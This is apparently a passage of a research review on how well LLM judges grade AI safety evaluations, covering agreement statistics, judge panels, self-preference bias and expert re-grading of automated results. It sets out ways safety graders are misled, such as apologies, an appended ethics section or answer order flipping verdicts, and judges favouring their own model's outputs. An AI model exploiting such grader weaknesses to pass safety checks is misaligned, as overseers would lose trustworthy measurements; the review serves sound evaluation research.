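The study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis follows the usual design. The researchers adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients and collected 64 replies from four models. Two people independently answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 over the 448 labels, then settled their differences to produce a consensus. Against that consensus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, Alibaba's Qwen 0.68 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74.

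Neither rater had clinical training, although clinicians helped develop the questions and gave the raters guidance. The results therefore show that the best judge can apply clinicians' written criteria nearly as consistently as two careful laypeople, but not that a psychiatrist would give the same labels. Every message also expressed a delusion or hallucination, so the study could not test how the judges would grade replies to users without psychosis.

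In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared a panel of five LLM judges with human annotators on a larger sample. The benchmark presents harmful requests as text, images, sound, video and mixtures of these. The judges vote on whether the tested model understood the input, whether its response is harmful and whether it refused. Three trained annotators independently labelled 500 responses, sampled proportionally across models and input types. The judges' majority vote agreed with the human majority with an average kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.84 among the annotators themselves.

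Harmfulness was the hardest of the three questions, with a kappa of 0.78. The other statistics published for this question imply that the judges missed about one in nine of the responses that people considered harmful. The researchers examined 39 disagreements about harm and attributed 24 to borderline severity, ten to cultural context and only five to real errors by the judges. The published accuracy of 89.6% implies 52 disagreements, so the analysis seems to omit 13. The classification is generous to the judges because it counts agreement with the human majority as correct but does not count most disagreements as errors.

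Westminster City Council in London took a different statistical approach when it tested an assistant for its public website. Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, had two people and one LLM judge, GPT-4.1 nano, independently score 118 test conversations on seven measures. They then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore provide evidence that two sets of scores are equivalent. An ordinary significance test cannot, because a failure to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. On six measures, the scores were between 3.8 and 14.1 times as likely if human and automated grading were equivalent as if they differed. On the seventh, conciseness, the judge graded much more harshly than the people did.

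But "equivalent" here means that the judge and the people gave similar scores overall, and they could still have disagreed about individual conversations. If the people flagged five conversations as unsafe and the judge flagged five others, their rates would be identical, but the judge would have missed every one the people flagged. A kappa, or the share of conversations flagged by people that the judge also flagged, would be more informative about safety.

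In the council's validation sample of 118 conversations, neither the human nor the automated scores were enough to establish whether the assistant met a 95% safety threshold. After passing the check, the judge scored all 865 conversations alone and rated the assistant's messages safe in 98.6% of them, which cleared the threshold. At that rate, about two of the 118 conversations would have been unsafe, so the certainty of the final result depends on a judge that was tested on almost no failures.

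*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported an older figure that is higher than any of these, a kappa of 0.86 between human raters and GPT-4o. Both graded whether models refused risky requests in 314 categories. The raters were the benchmark's own authors, so the figure shows that GPT-4o applied the rubric much as its makers did, and outsiders might have applied it differently. GPT-4o had separate instructions for each category, most of which it had drafted and people had checked. Zeng and colleagues contrast their result with the 0.69 that earlier researchers reported for one fixed set of instructions. Detailed instructions probably help, but they may not explain the whole difference, because the two figures come from separate studies.

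*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports that its two automated judges agreed with three human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The comparison covered 80 samples, each scored from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, which the paper presents as 1,600 scores. The 20 scores for each text are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. Most principles are also irrelevant to most texts, which makes agreement easier. For example, when a user asks about weapons, a person and an automated judge will easily agree that the answer does not infringe intellectual property.

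### Overt harm and faulty advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by researchers from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, shows where LLM judges disagree with one another. The researchers gave six judges the same responses and collected no human labels. One group of 300 responses gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, or made automated decisions about people. Another 56 answered requests about violence, extremism, self-harm or crime. All the requests were AIR-BENCH prompts or variations on them.

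The agreement measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa but can handle more than two graders. When the judges decided whether an English response was safe, alpha was 0.60 for the violent group and −0.04 for the advice group, which is slightly worse than chance. Raw agreement was 92% and 74%, respectively.

Even without human labels, these figures limit how often the judges could have agreed with people. When two judges label a response differently, at least one of them must differ from the human label. Pairs of judges disagreed on 26% of the advice, so the average judge must differ from any set of human labels on at least 13% of it. For the violent group, the minimum is 4%. The true rates could be much higher, because judges can agree with each other and still differ from people.

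Much of the disagreement about advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give advice in regulated fields. The other judges were far more permissive. This disagreement is about policy, so more careful reading would not resolve it. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether unlicensed financial advice is unsafe in itself, or only when it is wrong or lacks a warning.

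Other inconsistencies look like plain mistakes. Some responses predicted a person's credit score in one sentence with no caveat, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to flag the omission, although it had been instructed to check for a warning. The researchers concluded that it was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. This could explain part of the gap between the two groups, since bad advice often fails because it omits something, while violent instructions are dangerous because of their content.

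### Why a high percentage can mislead

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three general benchmarks rather than safety tests and took the reference labels from those benchmarks. The largest comparison with human experts used 2,391 items from MT-Bench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The judges matched the experts on 79% to 85% of items, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's percentage agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than its kappa on a 100-point scale.

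Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third when there are three possible labels. That explains less than half of the gap for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If it had agreed with people on 85% of all items, its kappa would have been about 0.78 instead of 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The 85% figure leaves out every item that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement on only about 67% of all items.

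The judges were therefore good at picking the answer people preferred, but poor at recognizing when people saw no difference. In safety grading, the closest equivalent to a tie is a borderline response. Researchers who drop borderline responses from a validation sample, perhaps because their human raters could not agree, will inflate their results in the same way.

A judge's good result on one task is also weak evidence that it will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so the choice of judge mattered far more there than on MT-Bench. A developer who cites a judge's record on everyday chatbot answers has therefore shown little about how well it grades answers on pathogens.

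Repeatability also can't replace validation, because a grader can repeat the same bias. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time it graded the same items, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when Norman and colleagues showed it every pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have done so half the time. A regulator who checked only whether the result was reproducible would have missed this bias. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeated runs, a check with the answers swapped, a chance-corrected measure and validation on two contrasting benchmarks.

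### When the people disagree among themselves

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to define than violence. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used a Gemini model to grade 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini family, then had five people rate 73 of them. Keough chose those 73 mainly because the judge's repeated votes on them varied. The raters were Keough, three family members and another person from the same circle. They did not know which model had written each response, but they were not blind to the study's hypothesis.

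The judge matched the human consensus with a kappa of 0.78 on the basic verdict of whether the model had given in to the user, while the people's average kappa with one another was only 0.58. Most of the difference arises because the judge was compared with a merged label and the people were compared with other individuals. With about three raters per response, people who agree with one another at 0.58 should agree with their own majority at about 0.79, so the judge did about as well as one more rater would have done.

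Even that conclusion is uncertain. Only nine of the 73 responses were sycophantic by consensus, and the judge missed three of them. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's kappa is 0.42 to 1.00.

Agreement was much lower when the task was to rate how sycophantic a response was on a scale from 1 to 5. The human raters' kappa with one another fell to 0.21, and the judge's scores correlated at only 0.23 with their average. The judge's errors can hardly explain all of that low correlation, since the raters had no common standard for the judge to match.

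The human raters also seem to have interpreted the rubric differently from the judge. The rubric separates flattering a user from complying with a request, but the people's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the judge's scores on the same responses. Three other LLM judges, scoring a larger sample, also kept the two fairly separate. So the models may have followed the written definitions more closely than the people did. Whether that makes their labels better depends on whether the definitions capture what is harmful about sycophancy, which agreement figures don't measure.

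Keough reported a human-human agreement of 0.71 in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn the figure. It apparently came from 18 responses and three raters, after a fourth who agreed with none of the others was excluded. The disclosure is commendable, and it shows how easily researchers can change the human agreement figure by choosing raters. Excluding a rater who disagrees makes a rubric look clearer, but many other people may read the rubric as that rater did.

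The significance of a grader's agreement with people therefore depends on how well those people agree with one another. If they nearly always give the same label, a grader that matches them has captured a standard they share. Otherwise, the majority label may depend on whom the researchers recruited, and a grader that matches one panel could fail to match another. In the chatbot audit mentioned earlier, the LLM judge matched clinicians better than they matched one another, and it may have come close to the judgment of an average clinician. That is useful for estimating a rate, but it can't settle a case on which clinicians are divided.

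With only one human rater, researchers cannot tell whether a disagreement is the model's mistake or the rater's. In a separate test at Westminster, an analyst had marked which of 23 themes appeared in each of 721 survey responses, a total of 16,583 yes-or-no decisions. The larger models found many themes that the analyst had not marked, and several models often found the same ones. Knights and colleagues accept that the models may have been too liberal, but point out that the analyst may have missed some themes. Counting every extra theme as a model error would assume that the analyst missed none.

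### Panels of judges

Combining several judges might be more reliable than using one. In the psychosis study, the three-judge panel scored 0.74, well above its members' average of 0.66 but slightly below the best member's score. A panel is therefore a sensible choice when it isn't known in advance which judge is best. Once a validation sample has identified the best judge, using it alone may work better, because weaker judges on a panel can outvote it when it is right.

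A panel does help with one kind of noise that repeated runs of a single judge cannot reduce. Many researchers run the same judge three times and take the majority. Keough had four judges score 1,200 responses three times each and found that about a third of the variation in sycophancy scores did not come from differences between the responses. Roughly half of that third came from which judge did the scoring, and the rest from the same judge scoring the same response differently across runs. Repeated runs of one judge can average out only the latter.

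But the judges may differ because they use incompatible definitions, as they did when Claude Haiku 4.5 treated financial advice as objectionable in itself. Voting then favors the definition that most of the chosen models use, so replacing two of them could change a product's measured safety even if the product stayed the same. The Canadian and Singaporean researchers suggest checking how well judges agree on the specific question before combining their verdicts.

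Split votes may be more useful than the majority verdict because they direct human effort to the hard cases. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the five judges were unanimous on harmfulness for 66% of responses and split four to one on 23%. The remaining 12% split three to two and went to people for review. If all 11 tested models answered all 23,328 items, people would still have had to review about 30,000 responses for harmfulness alone.

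Sending only split votes to people also leaves unanimous mistakes uncorrected, and leading models tend to share their errors. The evaluator never learns how often the panel is unanimous but wrong. Having people also grade a small random sample of the unanimous votes would show this at little extra cost.

### Which labels the evidence supports

Agreement with people depends more on the question than on the judge. These figures are for the panels in the first two studies and for the single judge in Keough's:

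| Question | Study | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply fail to suggest professional help? | Psychosis study | Kappa 0.97 |
| Did the model refuse? | *Omni-SafetyBench* | Kappa 0.83 |
| Is the response harmful? | *Omni-SafetyBench* | Kappa 0.78 |
| Does the reply embellish the user's delusion? | Psychosis study | Kappa 0.34 |
| How sycophantic is the response, from 1 to 5? | Keough | Correlation 0.23 |

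Agreement is high when specific words in the response decide the answer, such as a refusal or the suggestion to see a doctor, and low when the grader must judge a matter of degree or infer how a reader would take the response. Agreement among the six judges in the Canadian and Singaporean study followed the same pattern. On requests about violence and similar harms, their alpha was 0.90 for whether the model refused, 0.60 for whether the response was safe and 0.03 for whether it was culturally sensitive.

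Evaluators may therefore be tempted to report refusal rates, which graders measure well and which are easy to validate. But a model can refuse at first and still give dangerous information later in the same response. None of these studies tested whether graders can tell if a technical plan for causing mass harm would work. Judging this usually takes a specialist, and two untrained raters could agree perfectly and both be wrong.

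The validation samples also vary in how much they can support:

| Study | Responses labelled by people | Responses graded by LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis study | 64 | 64 |
| Keough | 73 | 8,830 |
| Li and colleagues | 80 | About 615,000 |
| Knights and colleagues | 118 | 865 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500 | About 257,000 |

A random sample of 500 measures a grader's overall error rate about as well for 257,000 responses as for 10,000, so the small shares are not a problem in themselves. The number of failures in the sample does matter, and so does whether the grader's errors are spread evenly across the groups the researchers want to compare.

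By these standards, *Omni-SafetyBench* has good evidence for its overall harm figures. Its published statistics imply that people considered around 200 of the 500 responses harmful, which is enough to estimate the share that the automated judges missed, to within about four percentage points. But the benchmark compares 24 types of input, with only about 21 of the 500 responses for each, so the sample would probably not reveal whether the judges miss more harm in responses to video than to text. Such errors should not account for the large differences between models, whose safety scores run from 0.30 to 0.78, but they may account for differences of a few hundredths.

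Li and colleagues rely more heavily on a smaller sample. They found that for all 15 models tested, the written-out reasoning was on average more harmful than the final answers. The largest gap was 0.028 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to one extra point on one of the 20 principles in slightly more than half of the responses. A judge that scored rambling reasoning slightly more harshly than polished answers would produce the same gap, and a bias that small would be hard to detect with 80 samples. Their individual examples are more convincing. In one, a model's reasoning went through poisons, doses and ways to avoid detection before the model refused to help, and any reader can confirm that the refusal came too late.

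A validation sample meant to support a safety claim needs many more unsafe responses than most of these samples contain. To measure a miss rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 140 responses that people consider unsafe, and Keough's sample had nine. If one response in 20 is unsafe, they would have to label about 2,800 random responses to find that many, or deliberately add more responses that the grader flagged or that panel members disagreed on.

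## Tests of whether graders can be misled by wording and context

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reason. Suppose a validation sample has 250 safe and 250 unsafe answers. Models often apologize when they refuse, so 80% of the safe answers open with an apology and none of the unsafe ones do. A program that labels answers safe if they open with an apology and unsafe otherwise would get 450 of the 500 right. Its kappa would be 0.80, the same as between the two human raters in the psychosis study. But if the next model apologizes and then helps anyway in half of its unsafe answers, the program will label that half safe.

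To expose the shortcut, researchers have to change something that shouldn't affect the grade, or something that should, and see whether the grade changes. Another validation sample with the same pattern wouldn't expose the shortcut.

### Apologies and other surface wording

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 LLM judges from five model families. Trained annotators wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and child sexual abuse, and compared 2,303 pairs of answers for safety. The judges then compared the same pairs. The researchers also altered answers while leaving their harmful content in place. They added an opening apology, a fake source or a friendly closing offer of more help, or had a model reword the answer at greater length. In another test, they swapped the order of the two answers.

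In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was a tie. Apologies skewed preferences by up to 98%, the paper's headline figure. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer.

That figure is easy to misread. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny preference for apologies can decide every comparison. The test shows that a bias exists and which way it points, but not how often it would outweigh a real difference in safety. The second test is closer to ordinary use. The researchers altered every answer from one of two competing models and measured how far its win rate moved. Results for seven of the judges were:

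| Judge | Apology, near-identical answers | Apology, competing models | Order, competing models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

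The first column of numbers gives the altered copy's wins minus its losses, as a percentage of comparisons. The next two give changes in win rate in percentage points, and a negative figure for order means the judge favoured the second answer. If one model apologizes before every answer, a 15-point shift is still large enough to reverse a close comparison between two models. Longer wording moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, and the friendly ending by no more than about two. Fake sources mostly counted against an answer, by up to eight points.

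Judges that agreed more with people did not reliably resist these changes better. Apologies hardly affected Command R Plus, but it tied for the lowest agreement. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but strongly preferred whichever answer came first. Larger models usually agreed with people more than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently harder to mislead. In three of the five families, order affected the smaller model less.

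Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reran the judges on unchanged pairs, with the randomness setting at zero. Up to 5.7% of a judge's verdicts changed because of small variations in how the servers process requests. Most of these changes cancelled out, and no model's win rate moved by more than a percentage point. Such noise has little effect on a comparison over thousands of answers, but it could change the verdict on a single answer that a regulator has asked about.

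Panels helped in part. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two favour opposite positions. But ten of the 11 judges, including all three on this panel, favoured apologies to some degree, so the panel could not balance out that bias. A panel can cancel a bias only if its members lean in different directions, so evaluators have to measure those leanings before choosing the members.

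Similar mistakes occur without any deliberate alteration. In a joint exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model answered a request in Telugu about unauthorized deepfake advertising with a step-by-step procedure and a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer, citing the ethics section. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a model rewrote each piece of advice in ten ways, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions of the same advice the same safety label only 78% of the time. Some of that variation may be reasonable, because a few rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, and overconfident financial advice is arguably less safe.

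None of this shows that people would do better. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators graded only the original answers, so it is unknown how many of them an apology would have swayed. Unlike the automated judges, they also had detailed training in what counts as safe.

### Judges that keep to their old policy

A grader should also change its verdict when the rubric changes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety grading. The judges had to decide whether each request was unsafe under a policy in their instructions. The main dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

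The ordinary policy allowed neutral information on sensitive subjects. One variant classed everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. Following these variants would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. When the researchers removed the policy, the judges' accuracy, measured against the ordinary policy, stayed almost the same, which suggests that they had been relying on what they learned in training.

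The judges could follow strange rules that did not conflict with their training. Under a policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe, most scored above 95% on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. But when the researchers applied the same policy to the original prompts, none of which broke it, the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of them.

Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered categories more than doubled the judges' response to the changed policies. This is evidence that the judges could understand the new rules but had strong associations with the word "unsafe". The replacement does not reliably improve accuracy, because a judge that changes more verdicts may also change some that should have stayed the same. Accuracy rose in eight of the ten reported comparisons for the changed policies, but in one it fell from 68% to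 49%.

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether judges could use new facts. They wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024 and gave the judges a short explanation of each unfamiliar term. The explanations improved the average F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did not reduce the score much. The judges therefore used explanations of new terms more readily than new definitions of harm.

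Some rigidity is desirable, since a safety grader that accepts any definition of harm is easier to manipulate. Rigidity is a problem when a developer's rubric is deliberately stricter than usual, as Anthropic's was for safer-injection advice. A judge that fell back on a more permissive standard would pass answers that should fail under the rubric, and the system card would describe a rubric that the judge had not applied.

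Small changes of wording can also affect verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, four LLM judges of AI agents' behaviour reacted about as strongly to cosmetic rewrites of a policy as to real changes in its rules. Alloula and colleagues found that rewording the instructions left most judges' accuracy steady. Both results can hold, because accuracy stays level if as many verdicts become right as become wrong.

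This experiment can't show whether people adapt better than LLM judges to different policies. The annotators recorded only each prompt's subject and severity, and the researchers used those records to work out the correct verdict under each policy, so no person had to call a self-harm prompt safe. Developers could divide the work the same way, with an LLM judge recording the subject and severity and ordinary code applying the policy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking judges specific questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of which answer is safer.

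People can neglect context too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbot refusals, the way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. The participants were ordinary users rather than trained graders, and a refusal differs from a helpful answer in more than style. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that a human reader will give intent its proper weight.

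### Models that grade their own answers

A model used to grade another model from the same developer may favour it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested for this bias using criteria where the right answer was certain, such as whether a program passes a test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If a judge passes 30% of its own failed outputs and 20% of the others', the ratio is 1.5.

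On instruction-following tasks, most of the 12 judges had ratios slightly above 1. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because 97% of its verdicts on those tasks were correct, and the ratio can be very large even when both error rates are small. It was also high partly because a strong model's failures are harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was mostly between 7 and 15, which is still a large bias.

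No program can determine the right grade for a health conversation, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five of the 12 judges as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of nearly five points out of 100, and the small Gemma 4B gave itself almost 11. Claude Sonnet's bonus was 1.5 points and Llama 4 Maverick had none, but both were among the five reference judges, which probably makes their bonuses look smaller than they are. If a bonus like GPT-5's carried over to safety scores, it would be larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests, which is less than two points.

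*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models favoured their own answers over others of about equal quality. Eight did, nine favoured the other model's answers and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably fairer. Having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, answers counted as about equal in quality if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given them similar scores, so any bias those two models share could distort the results.

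In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and it favoured other answers from its model family by about as much. Hiding the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%, so anonymizing answers is a weak safeguard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters and found no detectable family preference, with differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations. The literature review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as real but small, uneven and mostly a matter of style, and reports family effects of 3 to 12 points in other studies.

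The most relevant evidence for safety grading comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children. Across 7,489 decisions, AI judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family. Correcting for this did not substantially change how the tested models compared. This suggests that self-preference is a reason to distrust a small difference between models, but not to dismiss a large one.

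Human graders have an advantage over a model that judges its own answers, because they didn't write any of the answers being graded. But they may work for a company whose model is being graded, and none of these studies measured how staff grade their own company's model. A developer can also avoid most of the problem of self-grading without human graders, by using another company's model as the judge.

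### Length, tone and order in human grading

Of these studies, *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) best compares human and machine bias. It estimates how much various features of an answer raised or lowered a model's rating, using people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and an LLM judge's verdicts on WildBench, another set of real user requests. For scale, the best model on Chatbot Arena was rated 50 points above the tenth best.

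| Feature of the answer | Effect on human ratings | Effect on LLM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 41 | 48 |
| Favoured position in the pair | 3 | 38 |
| More formal | −15 | −4 |
| More positive in tone | 8 | 0.4 |
| Easier to read | 11 | −4 |

Order had almost no effect on people, but tone swayed them more than it swayed the LLM judge. Both preferred longer answers. For the same gap in length, the effect on the LLM judge was almost twice as large, but the overall figures are similar because the answers that people compared varied more in length. People and the LLM judge also graded different answers. A longer answer may deserve a better rating because it contains more information, which could be why Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found almost no effect when they lengthened answers without adding any.

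*Style Over Substance* (2023) found that experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 all favoured longer answers, the experts least and GPT-4 most. The order of the answers affected both people and models. The crowd workers also did little fact-checking, while the experts and GPT-4 caught some errors. A developer that replaced an LLM judge with crowd workers might therefore have reduced the bias towards length but missed more factual errors.

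Whether a bias shared by human and automated graders needs correcting depends on the purpose of the grading. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that if the aim is to match human preferences, researchers should correct only the differences between the two, since removing a shared preference would make them agree less. Safety grading aims to catch dangerous answers, so shared biases matter too. If people and programs both pass a dangerous answer because it is long and polite, their agreement doesn't make the grade reliable, and the bias gives no reason to prefer either kind of grader.

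Newer judge models seem to be less influenced by answer length. In a 2026 study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, since longer answers are often more complete, though the result comes from a general benchmark with a single rubric. Some recent models are still influenced by the order in which answers appear. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each position almost equally often, but GPT-5.4 chose one position about 58% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 about 59%.

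These averages can understate the inconsistency, because a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others will look balanced overall. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted individual reversals. When four judges had to choose the better of two summaries, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts, whereas choosing at random would reverse about half. Forcing a choice causes more reversals when the summaries are almost equally good, but a developer that ran each comparison only once would not know which verdicts to discard.

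Many safety graders label one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias them. An apology could still mislead them, and none of these 2026 studies repeated the apology test on newer judges or tried it on people.

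## What changed when experts re-graded automated results

Agreement studies measure how often people and an automated grader differ, but often do not explain why. A few evaluators have had experts re-grade automated results and explain their changes. Sometimes the grader had made a plain mistake. Other times the experts read the same rubric more strictly, or applied a standard that the automated test had not. These three causes are easy to confuse because each appears in a report as a lower score.

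### The petunia plans

In December 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) published *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink. *Long-Form Tasks* describes how the institute tested whether a model could guide someone through a long piece of laboratory work. The model wrote a step-by-step plan, and an LLM judge scored it from 0 to 10 using a rubric from experts in the field.

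To earn a given score, a plan must meet the requirements for that score and every lower one. The judge works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the plan fails. The score is meant to track the chance that the plan would succeed if someone followed it as written. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential, and the institute calls a plan that scores 5 or more "feasible". The judge graded each plan ten times, and the institute reported the median.

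Feasible plans matter most for safety, so the institute randomly picked five plans per task that the automated judge had rated feasible and asked two experts to grade them. One task was to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide but does not spread the change to other plants. The judge rated 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, the highest share for any model. The experts downgraded more than 70% of the "feasible" plans they checked.

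That figure arose mainly because many plans used a generic vector (the DNA that carries a new gene into the plant), while the rubric required them to name a particular one. The judge tended to accept this and the experts didn't. The experts kept closely to the rubric rather than relying on private knowledge or their own discretion. A reader who saw only the figure would probably conclude that they had caught the program in serious scientific errors, which would overstate what they found.

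Pencharz and colleagues then questioned the requirement to name a specific vector, asking whether it made a plan meaningfully more likely to work and how much detail a human expert would have given in reply to such a broad request. If the requirement is unnecessary, the institute can delete it, and many of the judge's original grades may have been right. If it is essential, the institute can state explicitly in the rubric that a generic vector fails. The experts applied the rubric more faithfully than the judge did, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so it is unknown whose grades better predicted success.

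The cumulative scale made this one disagreement look larger. A plan that fails a single requirement at level 5 scores 4, even if it meets everything at levels 6 to 10. The institute also kept a second score that gives one to four points for each requirement, whatever its level. On a rubric worth 50 points, the same plan might lose two points and still score 96%.

Grading each plan ten times could not have helped much either. If a judge misses the missing name in 80% of its runs, the median of ten gradings will reflect the lenient reading about 97% of the time. The institute's instructions may even have encouraged leniency. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, reproduces a prompt the institute used for grading shorter answers, which includes an instruction not to be pedantic about exact words. A similar line in the petunia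 prompt would explain much of the leniency.

The 70% figure is also less certain than it looks. If the petunia check followed the usual procedure, the experts saw five plans and downgraded at least four. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to nearly 100%. A downgraded plan can also still count as feasible, since one that falls from 9 to 7 remains above the threshold of 5, and Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many fell below it.

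### Checking only the passes

The experts re-graded only plans that the judge had called feasible, so their check could lower a model's score but not raise it. Pencharz and colleagues knew that the judge could also underrate plans, because it gives a low score to a plan that uses a valid approach the rubric's writers didn't list.

If 70% of o1-preview's "feasible" plans belonged below the threshold, roughly 26% of all its plans would still count as feasible. Nobody checked the 14% that the judge had failed, so the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 40%. The judge passed 61% of the plans from the second-best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 70% of those also belonged below the threshold, its true share could be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Because these ranges overlap, it would be unclear after the experts' check which model was better, although the automated scores put o1-preview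 well ahead.

A later study graded both passes and failures. *BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents on the analysis of microscope images, and an LLM judge decides whether each run meets a long list of items. A cell biologist among the paper's authors re-graded 20 runs without seeing the judge's decisions. Both reached a verdict on 922 items:

| | Biologist passed | Biologist failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
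| Judge passed | 623 | 68 | 691 |
| Judge failed | 48 | 183 | 231 |

The biologist changed 116 grades, turning 68 of the judge's passes (10%) into failures and 48 of its failures (21%) into passes. These changes largely offset each other, so the overall pass rate fell only from 75% to 73%. If the biologist had re-graded only the passes, the rate would have fallen to 68%, which is further from the fully checked rate than the judge's original 75%.

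Checking only the answers that the grader passed is a particular problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a missed positive is usually the worse error. The institute's own checks on short answers were better in this respect. According to Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, experts typically graded 50 answers per test whenever a new model was much more capable than earlier ones or came from an unfamiliar family, and they don't mention limiting these to answers the grader had passed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was usually between 0.75 and 0.90. The institute repeated the check because a grader that does well on a weaker model's answers may do badly on a stronger model's.

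*LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into instructions for people and laboratory machines. Its expert re-grading also has a sound design. Two experts graded each response in a 30% sample, drawn separately for each model and category, without knowing the automated judge's score or which model had written the response.

Developers face some pressure to disclose such checks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes expert grading as often the most credible method for complicated tasks. Under the standard, reports should state whether anyone validated the automated grader, how many experts took part and what qualified them. For full credit, a report must also give the level of agreement. It would help if reports also said which answers the experts saw, because the level of agreement can depend on this. In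 the microscope study, the biologist agreed with 90% of the judge's passes but only 79% of its failures, so a developer could truthfully publish just the higher figure.

### RAND's grader for laboratory protocols

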